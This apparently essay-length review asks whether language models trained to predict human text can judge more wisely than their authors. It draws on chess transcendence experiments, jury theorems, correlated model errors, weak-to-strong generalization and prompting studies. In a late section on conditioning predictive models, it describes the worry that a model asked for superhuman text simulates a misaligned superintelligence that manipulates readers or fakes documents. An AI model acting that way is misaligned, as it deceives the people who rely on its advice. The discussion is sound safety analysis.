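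The versions with access to long histories learned ellipses and predicted the orbits better than the Newtonian version did. So training for prediction favored Kepler's ellipses over Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian version by imposing a restriction they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

Kepler's laws would have been enough to predict Brahe's observations. Both experiments support the thought experiment's basic claim that a model can learn, by predicting a record, a regularity the record's author never knew, although these models had tidy simulated data and Vafa's had millions of solar systems to learn from. But the models didn't gain an understanding that carried over to a different question. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to consult an idealized reflector, which is valuable only if it can answer questions people haven't settled.

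### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

For large language models, the most direct evidence about prediction is the loss, which companies rarely publish. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He proposes perplexity, whose logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, as a shared measure of progress.

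*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probabilities these models gave the correct token was about 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

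People disagree about whether that acceleration is real and what caused it. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the figures may not correct for a change in how models divide text into tokens. The post also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had simply fixed long-standing problems with its training and released two years of accumulated research at once. The ceiling argument would be doubtful even if the loss were falling slowly, because models passed people at predicting text years ago and there is still structure in human writing for them to find.

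New theorems proved by AI are clear evidence against a ceiling on the ability of AI systems as a whole, but they don't show that the ability came from prediction alone. Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training.

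OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, doesn't lower its perplexity. This bears on Christiano's question because a model that did all its best thinking by imitating human steps should predict text better after writing some out. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens probably need no deliberation, so it could hide better predictions on the few that do.

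OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which probably contains little about personal problems such as family disputes. Even on one kind of text, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody yet has a way to infer a model's wisdom from its loss either.

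### What in a corpus would reward wisdom?

Predicting the entries in Tycho Brahe's journal rewards knowledge of astronomy, because the position of Mars helped determine what he wrote. Predicting text would reward wisdom in the same way only if something other than people's opinions helped determine the text.

Human text often records how practical judgments turned out. Suppose that political consultants are 90 percent sure of winning a certain kind of campaign, but that such campaigns win only 60 percent of the time. A model that shared the consultants' confidence would have an average loss of about 0.98 when predicting the line of a news report that gives the result. A model that gave the campaign a 60 percent chance would have a loss of about 0.67. Training therefore pushes the model to estimate the odds more accurately than the consultants do, even if every consultant in the corpus is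 overconfident. Medical case reports, company histories and memoirs also record how choices turned out.

The reward is weaker than it looks, though. The corpus records what happened after a choice, and seldom what would have happened otherwise. If Ron's candidate ran a cautious campaign and lost, no newspaper reported the result of the bold one. The order of the text also matters, because a model that has already seen the defeat in the headline can predict the rest of the article without foresight.

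On moral questions, text records what people said. When Willa persuades her children to put their relationship ahead of the money, the corpus may contain her advice, a columnist's opinion of it and an aunt's complaint. A model that predicts all three well has learned a lot about people. But whether Willa was right did not shape these texts the way Mars's position shaped Brahe's entries. On a clear night, Brahe would have recorded the same position whatever he believed about the planets, but people's moral verdicts change with their beliefs.

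Later regret is an imperfect substitute, because it is another judgment and people can regret the right choice. If one of the children wrote at sixty that the quarrel had ruined her life, predicting this would lower a model's loss whether or not she was right. Changes of moral opinion over centuries raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, and models trained only on old text can help test how much a corpus reveals about them. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that people gradually discover, might answer that those facts influence what people write. Even so, predicting a passing fashion would lower the loss as much as predicting a discovery, so a model could not use the loss to tell them apart.

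Predicting people's errors may be a model's best hope for good moral judgment. Suppose a judge gives harsher rulings when she is tired. A model predicts her rulings better if it learns separately how she rules when rested and how fatigue changes her rulings. Her rested verdict is closer to what an idealized reflector would say, and the model could represent that verdict even for a case she heard when exhausted. It can learn to separate the two because the corpus also contains her rested rulings. It has no such contrast to learn from when nearly every judge makes the same error all the time. If Kulveit is right about economy, a model will learn that kind of error as part of how people judge.

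### What an able predictor would write

Brahe's case also shows why the ceiling on output remains, even for a model that knows more than the writer it imitates. Brahe believed that the Sun circled the Earth and that the other planets circled the Sun. Suppose a model had worked out the ellipses from his journal, and then had to continue the opening of a treatise in which he explained how the heavens were arranged. It would write that the Sun circles the Earth, because Brahe would have written that. It would use the ellipses only if the prompt were a page of the journal, just as Cunningham's model would use its hidden cycle only when continuing an observer's record.

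One commenter made the same objection with chess. A model trained on human games would learn to play human chess, and Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it, even though predicting Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at his best might require a brilliant understanding of the game. Another commenter replied that if the records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess after a prompt announcing that White wins.

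That trick depends on the rules of chess, which determine who won regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves. If an editor labeled some of the rulings in a corpus "the wise verdict", the label would only reflect the editor's opinion.

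## Can a model trained on many people judge better than any one of them?

An editor who labels verdicts as wise passes their own mistakes on to the model. A corpus contains the judgments of millions of people who make different mistakes, and a model trained on all of them might avoid many of those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on chess, where ratings give a fairly objective measure of a player's judgment.

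### Cancelling errors in chess

They use the word transcendence for a model that outperforms every expert whose data it learned to imitate. Suppose that k experts, f₁ to f_k, produced the data, and that R(f) is the average reward an expert or model f earns on the test questions. A trained model f̂ transcends its sources if

R(f̂) > max {R(f₁), …, R(f_k)}

At a temperature of 1 this is impossible in their setting, because a perfect predictor earns only the experts' average.

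Lowering the temperature can change this. Near a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest probability in the experts' combined data, which amounts to holding a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the winning answers score higher on average than the best expert's answers, the model also outperforms the best expert at every temperature below some threshold.

The vote can succeed even when each expert is usually wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, two experts favor different wrong answers. If each gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, and otherwise one answers A and the other B, then the right answer makes up 40 percent of their combined data and each wrong answer 30 percent. At a low temperature, the model therefore almost always gives the right answer.

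For the chess experiment, the researchers used about a billion games that people had played on lichess.org. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, on games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. (The average player has a rating of about 1,500.) The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or any ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

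At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. At higher temperatures their advantage disappeared. The model trained on players rated below 1,500 only roughly matched those players.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make one blunder. Since they blunder in different places, the vote avoids most of the blunders.

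Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. Random slips may account for the difference between a player rated 1,000 and one rated 1,500, but they don't account for the difference between 1,500 and 2,000. In common positions, the moves of players below 1,500 did vary less than those of players below 1,000. Maia 1, an earlier chess model with a different design, learned from players rated 1,100 to 1,200 and also reaches about 1,500. Perhaps voting removes individual blunders up to about that level, and the remaining mistakes are ones most of these players make. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the models' small size.

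Going from 1,000 to 1,500 takes a player from weak to average. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### A vote among 101 advisers

The mathematics of majority votes goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

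Suppose 101 independent advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each adviser has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

Real advisers face a mix of questions. Suppose they tend to be right on 80 out of 100 and share a misconception about the other 20.

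| Expected number of right answers | 80 questions where each adviser is right 60% of the time | 20 questions where each adviser is right 40% of the time | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Majority of 101 advisers | 78 | less than 1 | 79 |

The majority does much better overall than any of its members. But on the 20 questions with a shared misconception, it gets almost none right, while a single adviser would get eight. Adding more advisers hardly helps, since the majority vote of even a million would get 80 questions right and 20 wrong.

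The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a more realistic theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that covers this case. The theorem assumes that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups are then more likely to be right, but as they grow, their chance of being right approaches the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. In the example, this limit is 80 percent.

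A low temperature is only a rough substitute for a vote when the answer is advice rather than a chess move. The software applies the temperature to each token, so a view can lose because its supporters phrase it in different ways. Suppose 40 percent of authors begin their answer with "Yes", and the 60 percent who disagree are split evenly among "No", "Never" and "Don't". The model begins with "Yes" at a temperature near zero, although most authors hold the opposite view.

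### Why authors go wrong together

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that can mislead many voters at once, including shared evidence, concepts, methods and distractions. Most jurors will believe a witness who lies convincingly, even if they never speak to one another.

Authors who live in the same era share much of their evidence and most of their concepts, so they can also share errors. Ron's fellow political consultants may all rely on polls that miss the same group of voters. Everyone in Willa's society may assume that an eldest child should get the largest share of the family's money, and training a model on another thousand advice columns would only make it more confident of that.

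How often authors make the same mistakes doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote can be. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that majority voting has a minimum error rate above zero only when shared causes sometimes make voters more likely to be wrong than right. In the example of the 100 questions, the correlation between one adviser being right and another being right is only about 0.03, yet there are 20 questions that the majority will almost always get wrong. If advisers are instead right 95 percent of the time on half of the questions and 55 percent of the time on the rest, the correlation is about 0.21, but the majority of a large enough group gets nearly every question right.

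Averaging numerical estimates is less forgiving, because the average retains any bias that the estimates share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the variance of the error in an average of k estimates as

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is the variance of one estimate's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The second term shrinks toward zero as k grows, but the first doesn't change. If twelve evaluators have biases that correlate at 0.9, averaging removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random noise meanwhile falls to 29 percent of one evaluator's, so the panel looks much more reliable than one evaluator while remaining nearly as biased.

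### How often models and people err together

Researchers have recently measured the errors that language models share, which gives indirect evidence about human authors. Training on many authors should make a model less likely to repeat mistakes that only a few of them make, so the mistakes shared by models from many companies probably include some that many authors make. Similar designs and training methods could also lead models to share mistakes.

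*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different architectures and came from different companies.

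*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the majority answer was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine models provide about as much information as two independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

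Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about four to six independent votes, which suggests that people's errors are more varied. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so this method can't detect a mistake that most people share.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 small models on questions that ask for a rough quantity. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme questions. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.65 means that averaging any number of models would reduce the typical error by at most about a fifth. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation, but features of the questions might explain some of it.

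Copies of a better model can still make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model each infer something about a teammate in a cooperative task. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about 32 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 percent. But the chance that all three copies were wrong about the same teammate fell only from 16 to 9 percent. If the stronger model's errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15 percent. So when one copy of the stronger model was wrong, the other two usually were too. Beaumaster and Schrater also found a milder version of this pattern in people.

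Communication can worsen a shared bias. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports that people made larger errors when their group began with a stronger shared bias, even after accounting for each person's own bias. The shared bias also gave other members' opinions more influence over later judgments. Authors read one another too, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

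A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the voters have the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

These studies have answer keys, which moral questions mostly lack. To measure shared moral error in the same way, researchers would need a key that didn't come from people who might share the error.

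### Choosing the author who knows

A model can do better than a vote if it can tell who is likely to know the answer. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and distinguish it from skill denoising, the kind of error-cancelling that happened in chess. To study both, they invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a model couldn't have learned them anywhere else. Simulated experts each held a mixture of true and false beliefs about this fictional world and wrote paragraphs about it. They then trained a GPT-2 model on the paragraphs and tested how many facts it could complete correctly.

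In the denoising experiment, the experts' false beliefs were random. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right at a temperature of zero, though at a temperature of 1 it did about as well as a single expert. The correct answer could be the most common one even when only 20 percent of the experts knew it, because the other 80 percent disagreed with one another. If those 80 percent had all believed the same falsehood, the model would have given that falsehood as its answer at a temperature of zero.

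To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different specialties. Each expert knew 1 percent of the facts in some runs and 10 percent in others. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model got nearly every fact right. The more the experts wrote about other areas, the less accurate the model became.

Specialization can overcome even a widespread misconception, because specialists write more about their subject. Suppose 900 people share a false belief about heart disease and each write one sentence about it, while 100 cardiologists each write 20 correct sentences. The correct view then takes up 2,000 of the 2,900 sentences, or about 69 percent. A model sampled at a low temperature will give the correct view, although nine in ten authors believe the false one.

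For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling from their combined data can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is how well expert a answers a given question, g_a is the probability that text on that question comes from expert a, and E averages over the test questions. The condition is that experts write more on the questions where they do better. Daphne probably meets this condition, since doctors write most of the technical literature on hearts. It is much less clear that the wisest people write the most about family quarrels. People often write about a quarrel because they are still angry.

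### Combining what different authors know

Voting and selection both choose among answers that people have already given. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no such method can succeed when every answer is wrong. When science questions were multiple choice, the models almost never all missed the same one. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that every model missed. Going beyond this limit requires constructing an answer that nobody gave.

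Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization." Suppose one expert knows that Mira's teacher was Tomas, and another knows that Tomas was born in Velden. Neither can say where Mira's teacher was born, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. They then asked it two-step questions whose answers required facts from different experts.

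The model got nearly all the individual facts right but answered only 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with about 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the score to 37 percent, and letting the model write down the intermediate step (here, Tomas) raised it to over 60 percent. Writing down the step helps because it splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer.

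Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills. Every answer in the last experiment follows from two facts that somebody already knew. An idealized reflector might reach a conclusion by combining known facts, but it might also need a moral concept that no author has thought of.

Cunningham's formal model describes when combining authors' answers lets an imitator beat the authors, and when it makes the imitator worse. In his model, every question has several features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them. People see the true answers to some questions, estimate the weights and write down their own answers. A computer then estimates the weights from what people wrote.

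Suppose two doctors are predicting how many days patients will need to recover from an operation. One has learned that old smokers need 20 days and young smokers need 14. The other has learned that old smokers need 20 days and old non-smokers need 15. Neither has treated a young non-smoker. The first doctor's records show that being young shortens recovery by 6 days, and the second's show that not smoking shortens it by 5. A computer given both sets of records can predict that a young non-smoker will need 20 − 6 − 5 = 9 days. This is correct if the effects of age and smoking add together, as Cunningham's model assumes.

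How well a model judges depends on what the people it learns from choose to write. If one person writes down everything she has observed, the model's answers match her beliefs, including the mistaken ones. If she adds random noise to her answers, the model does better than she does because it can average out the noise. If she leaves out some of her observations, it does worse.

If two doctors have treated different kinds of patients and each writes only about what they have observed, a model trained on their writing gets more information than either doctor has. Cunningham conjectures that if they also write down their guesses about everything else, the model will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each doctor on the kinds of patients that doctor has treated, because it would mix that doctor's knowledge with the other's guesses.

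That result is discouraging for moral wisdom, because most moral writing consists of conclusions, whereas doctors' records contain many observations that other doctors can combine. A model can combine Willa's knowledge of her children with a psychologist's knowledge of sibling rivalry, and so predict the effects of a compromise better than either could. Deciding how much the children's relationship is worth compared with the money is a different problem, because if authors supply only their verdicts on that, the model can do little more than count them.

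However, people's tacit knowledge lets them recognize good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones about 70 percent of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been attempting quite the same task as the model. If people also judge advice better than they give it, their judgments contain some wisdom that their own advice lacks. To acquire that wisdom, a model would have to learn from those judgments as well as from what people write.

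### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also improve on a single flawed teacher. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the answers of a weaker model, similar to GPT-2, and GPT-4 ended up significantly better than the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. One explanation was that the weaker model's answers merely led GPT-4 to use abilities it already had from its earlier training.

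A student model doesn't need existing knowledge to outperform its teacher. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (ICML 2025). They studied two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second layer learns. The teacher has few units and learns from the true answers. The student has many more units and can do better than the teacher, even though it learns only from the teacher's answers.

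The improvement depends on stopping the training early. Roughly speaking, a student model can learn the broad pattern in the teacher's answers before it learns to copy the teacher's mistakes. A human student might learn the general method from a teacher who sometimes makes arithmetic errors without picking up the errors.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's error does. This limit applies to a much wider class of models, including some in which the student starts out with better knowledge. So even a strong student can't learn to give nearly perfect answers from a teacher that is only slightly better than chance.

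A model trained on many people might judge better than any one of them if their mistakes are independent. Under that condition, Condorcet's theorem shows that enough voters who are each right 51 percent of the time can produce a majority that is almost always right. A single teacher makes the same mistake whenever the same question comes up, so asking again doesn't help. When nearly all the writers in a corpus share an error, they are more like one teacher than like many voters. A student's greater capacity isn't always enough to overcome consistent errors in what it learns from, though the proof of this covers simplified learners and doesn't apply directly to a large language model.

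### What pooling can give an idealized reflector

Pooling gives a model far more facts than any one author has, and the model can combine some of them to answer questions that nobody in the corpus could. This is probably pooling's greatest contribution to practical wisdom. An adviser who knew what Daphne knows about medicine and what Ron knows about elections might notice connections between the two subjects that neither Daphne nor Ron could see.

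Although pooling removes careless slips, votes on separate questions can produce a set of views that contradict one another. Suppose three advisers consider whether a father owes his daughter money:

| | Did he promise it? | Does the promise still bind him? | Does he owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

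Each adviser is consistent, but by majority vote they hold that the father made a binding promise and owes nothing. A language model could contradict itself in the same way if it answered these questions in separate conversations. In a single conversation it would probably say that he owes the money, because people who write the first two answers usually draw that conclusion. The verdict would then depend on the order of the questions.

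A majority vote among authors can't remove biases that most of them share. A model that can match text to its authors may still do better by giving more weight to those with a good record, but it needs some evidence of who has one.

Having many authors is also a poor substitute for thinking about a question for a long time. If a thousand people each consider a question for an hour, most of them will have the same first few thoughts. Some ideas come only after a person has worked through others, and pooling finished opinions doesn't develop them any further.

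Jury theorems are also harder to apply to moral questions, because they assume that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption doesn't require moral realism. The correct answer might follow from principles that a society has already constructed. A model that pooled the judgments of that society's authors could then apply those principles more reliably than any one author. But it would have no reason to reject a principle that they all accepted, which an idealized reflector is supposed to be able to do.

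The assumptions of an era are therefore the hardest thing for pooling to correct. A few authors may have seen where they were wrong, but as in the earlier inheritance example, sampling at a low temperature removes rare insights along with random slips.

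## What does a model write when asked for an author wiser than any in its data?

Pooling draws on judgments that people have already written down, but Ilya Sutskever's reply to the ceiling argument doesn't require the wisest judgment to be in the corpus. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever said that if the base model is smart enough, you can just ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He said such a person might not exist, but he thought the model had a good chance of extrapolating how one would behave.

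Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people." He argued that to predict people's words well, a model has to learn what produces them, including thoughts, feelings and ideas. It should then be able to predict someone with a combination of characteristics that nobody has, even someone with far greater mental ability than the rest of us. He added that this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

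Predicting someone with Daphne's medical knowledge and Willa's patience would be a short extrapolation of this kind, while predicting someone wiser than anyone who has ever lived would be a much longer one. In his reply, Sutskever also assumes that a model able to work out the wise person's answer will write it when asked.

### A blueprint for a fusion power plant

One of the first commenters on Trott's proposal, which asks a model to do what some person would have wanted after careful thought, challenged that last assumption. The commenter asked what text on today's internet follows a heading that promises blueprints for a fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build a working one, so any such blueprint is fictional or wrong. A base model that predicts the internet well will therefore produce a fictional or faulty blueprint rather than a working design.

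Trott asked whether this meant that nobody could trust a model trained on an internet that contains fabrications. The commenter said no, because most of what people write about why there are infinitely many primes is correct, so a model sampled at a low temperature should usually get the proof right. The problem arises when someone asks for something nobody can yet do. The commenter was also willing to assume that the model had absorbed everything known to the people who wrote its training data, including their tacit knowledge. A very capable model would use that knowledge to recognize that the blueprint was fiction.

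The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a council that has studied a moral question for a thousand years. Only novelists and satirists write the findings of such councils, so a good predictor would continue as they do. A fictional verdict can still be worth having, unlike a fictional power plant, because a novelist may be wise and may give the council her own best thinking about the question. But she also wants a good scene, and in fiction sages often speak in riddles and councils that have ruled for a thousand years are fairly often sinister.

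The commenter assumed the model would treat its prompt as a document from today's internet, while Sutskever assumed it would take the description of a wise person at face value. The training loss doesn't determine which assumption is right, as the earlier discussion of unfamiliar prompts showed.

### Getting a model to take the prompt at face value

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues tried some prompts of this kind on versions of GPT-3.5. When they gave one version the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem," it began by writing that, unfortunately, there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, to attribute the text to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction describing the report as a full solution. Naming a more credible source changed the kind of document the model produced.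 But that document may not have been the model's best attempt at solving the problem, and the researchers had no way to check.

They also considered asking for text from the future, when people may know more. GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone living in the present, and used "today" that way even when the prompt gave a later date. Another version often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. This fits the commenter's view that such a prompt produces present-day fiction. The evidence is weak, though, because the judgments were erratic. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it when it was dated 2100, and it accepted reports of midterm elections in years that have none. These versions of GPT-3.5 had also gone through post-training, so they weren't pure predictors.

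Commenters on the forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* discussed a similar case, in which a model trains only on scientific papers published up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, and is then given a title and a date in 2020. One commenter doubted that the model would produce a real 2020 paper rather than fiction that someone could have written in 2010. The model also could not infer some of the missing content, such as the properties of a bacterium discovered after 2010. Another commenter replied that a model would still reduce its loss by correctly predicting whatever it could infer from the older papers. Moral verdicts may depend less on such discoveries than biology does, so a model might be able to infer more of them.

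Hubinger and colleagues suggest several ways to make a model predict real text from an unusual source. Developers could attach the true date and web address to every document in the corpus, so that a prompt could specify a reliable site in a future year. They could also train the model on the corpus in chronological order, so that it always had to predict text later than anything it had seen. Or they could add more supporting evidence to the prompt, such as news reports about the document and signed endorsements from experts.

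These methods should work best for modest requests. Real panels of retired judges have spent two years on a question and published their conclusions, so a model should tend to continue a prompt about one as a serious report. No council has deliberated for a thousand years, so a prompt about one is more likely to be continued as fiction or parody. Adding endorsements from famous philosophers would rule out some of the parodies, but it would also make the document less likely to exist, and the model would then have to infer some other origin for the text.

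### When the likeliest author is an AI

One possible explanation for text wiser than any in the training data is that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, a model should have attributed such a game to exceptional human players, but by 2022 it should have assigned almost all the probability to a computer if the game was sufficiently strong. Now that AI systems have proved new theorems, a surprisingly good proof may also suggest that an AI wrote it.

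The inference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose people write 99 percent of the essays on some subject and AI systems write 1 percent. If one human essay in a million meets a very high standard, compared with one AI essay in a thousand, then an essay that meets the standard has about a 91 percent chance of coming from an AI. The higher the standard in the prompt, the more likely the model is to simulate an AI author.

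Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5. They asked it to complete an article called "The future of AI," and it ended its bland text with a note crediting an AI writer. When they asked for the author's name at the start, before there was any text to judge, it gave a human name, Sophia. Post-training might have made the model more likely to mention AI, but the different answers to the two prompts suggest that the text also mattered.

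Simulating an AI author could take a model past human wisdom, which the ceiling argument says can't happen. But Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked for something far beyond human ability will simulate a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's and which writes to manipulate its readers. This could be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent and has never seen any writing by a superintelligence. They compare such a model to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do. It would be unwise to trust that researcher's advice, even though they have only human ability.

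This danger also limits how unusual a prompt can safely be. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden superintelligence already exists and could fake any document, and only a 1 in a million chance that a real thousand-year council exists. It should then rate the superintelligence as about 100 times more likely to be the author. More evidence for the council doesn't help, because the superintelligence could fake that too.

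Hubinger and colleagues discuss ways to make a model less likely to simulate an AI author. One prompt would describe a nuclear war that destroyed the computer industry but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Developers could also train the model only on text written before powerful AI existed, or remove all AI-written text from the corpus. But a hidden superintelligence could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Another prompt would describe a world in which developers build AI safely, but whoever writes it needs some idea of how to build AI safely.

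They conclude that this kind of prompting has an upper limit, because asking for anything "fully beyond any conceivable human society" practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI doing it. Prompting could still produce judgment somewhat better than any existing person's, including the results of a long research project by capable people, but not the judgment of the most distant of Yudkowsky's extrapolated people, whose conclusions we couldn't understand.

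A simulated AI would also be a poor substitute for an idealized reflector, even if it were wise and honest. The reflector is meant to show what *people* would conclude if they knew more and thought longer, and an AI author might start from different values and reach different conclusions. Readers can check a proof whoever wrote it, but to accept a moral verdict they have to rely partly on the author's character, and the model's version of that character is a guess.

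### Asking for a higher score than any in the data

If a corpus labels its examples by quality, a prompt can ask for a high label instead of describing an imaginary author. In chess records, for instance, the players' ratings and the result often come before the moves. A model can then learn how play changes as ratings rise, and a user can ask for a rating higher than any in the training data. This is a small version of the extrapolation Sutskever proposed, and one whose results researchers can measure.

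Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the idea on video games and simulated robots in *Decision Transformer* (2021). They trained a model on records of play in which each action followed the situation and the total score the player went on to earn. After training, they gave the model a target score, and it predicted the actions of a player who would achieve it. In one small example, they trained the model only on random walks through a network of points, where shorter routes scored higher. When they asked for the highest score, it found the shortest routes, even though its training data contained no expert examples.

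On most of the tasks, the model's score rose with the target while the target stayed within the range of the data. Above that range, asking for more than the best score in the data helped in only a few games, such as the submarine game Seaquest, and the researchers describe the model as only sometimes capable of extrapolation. Raising the target therefore works reliably for choosing among the skill levels in the data, but much less reliably for exceeding them.

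*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyzes a further problem, which is chance. A high score can come from good decisions or from luck, so a model that predicts how high scores came about will imitate lucky gamblers as well as skilled players. Suppose 90 percent of political campaigns are cautious, and that 60 percent of these win but only 1 percent win by a landslide. The other 10 percent are bold, and only 30 percent of these win, but 10 percent win by a landslide. Given a prompt about a campaign that won by a landslide, a good predictor will describe a bold campaign about 53 percent of the time. A candidate who wants to win would be foolish to copy it, because bold campaigns usually lose.

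So asking for the most impressive outcome can make advice worse. Asking for a player's skill is better than asking for a single result, because skill is an average over many results. Heading a chess game with the news that White wins, as suggested earlier, has a similar weakness. Among weak players, White often wins because Black blunders, so the heading may lead the model to predict a blunder from Black more than brilliant moves from White. A rating of 2,800 gives the model more information about which moves to predict.

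A high rating in the prompt can't give a model ability it lacks. In 2023 the programmer Adam Karvonen tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with prompts that looked like the record of a chess game between two of the world's best players, whose ratings are around 2,800. The model played at about 1,800, which was far better than most language models of the time but about a thousand points below the ratings in the prompt.

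Karvonen also found that a prompt can make a model perform below its ability. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), he studied a model trained only on written records of chess games. It had learned to estimate the players' skill because this helped it predict their moves. If a game opened with random moves, the model played badly, as a weak player would. When Karvonen shifted its internal activity in the direction that represented greater skill, its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times.

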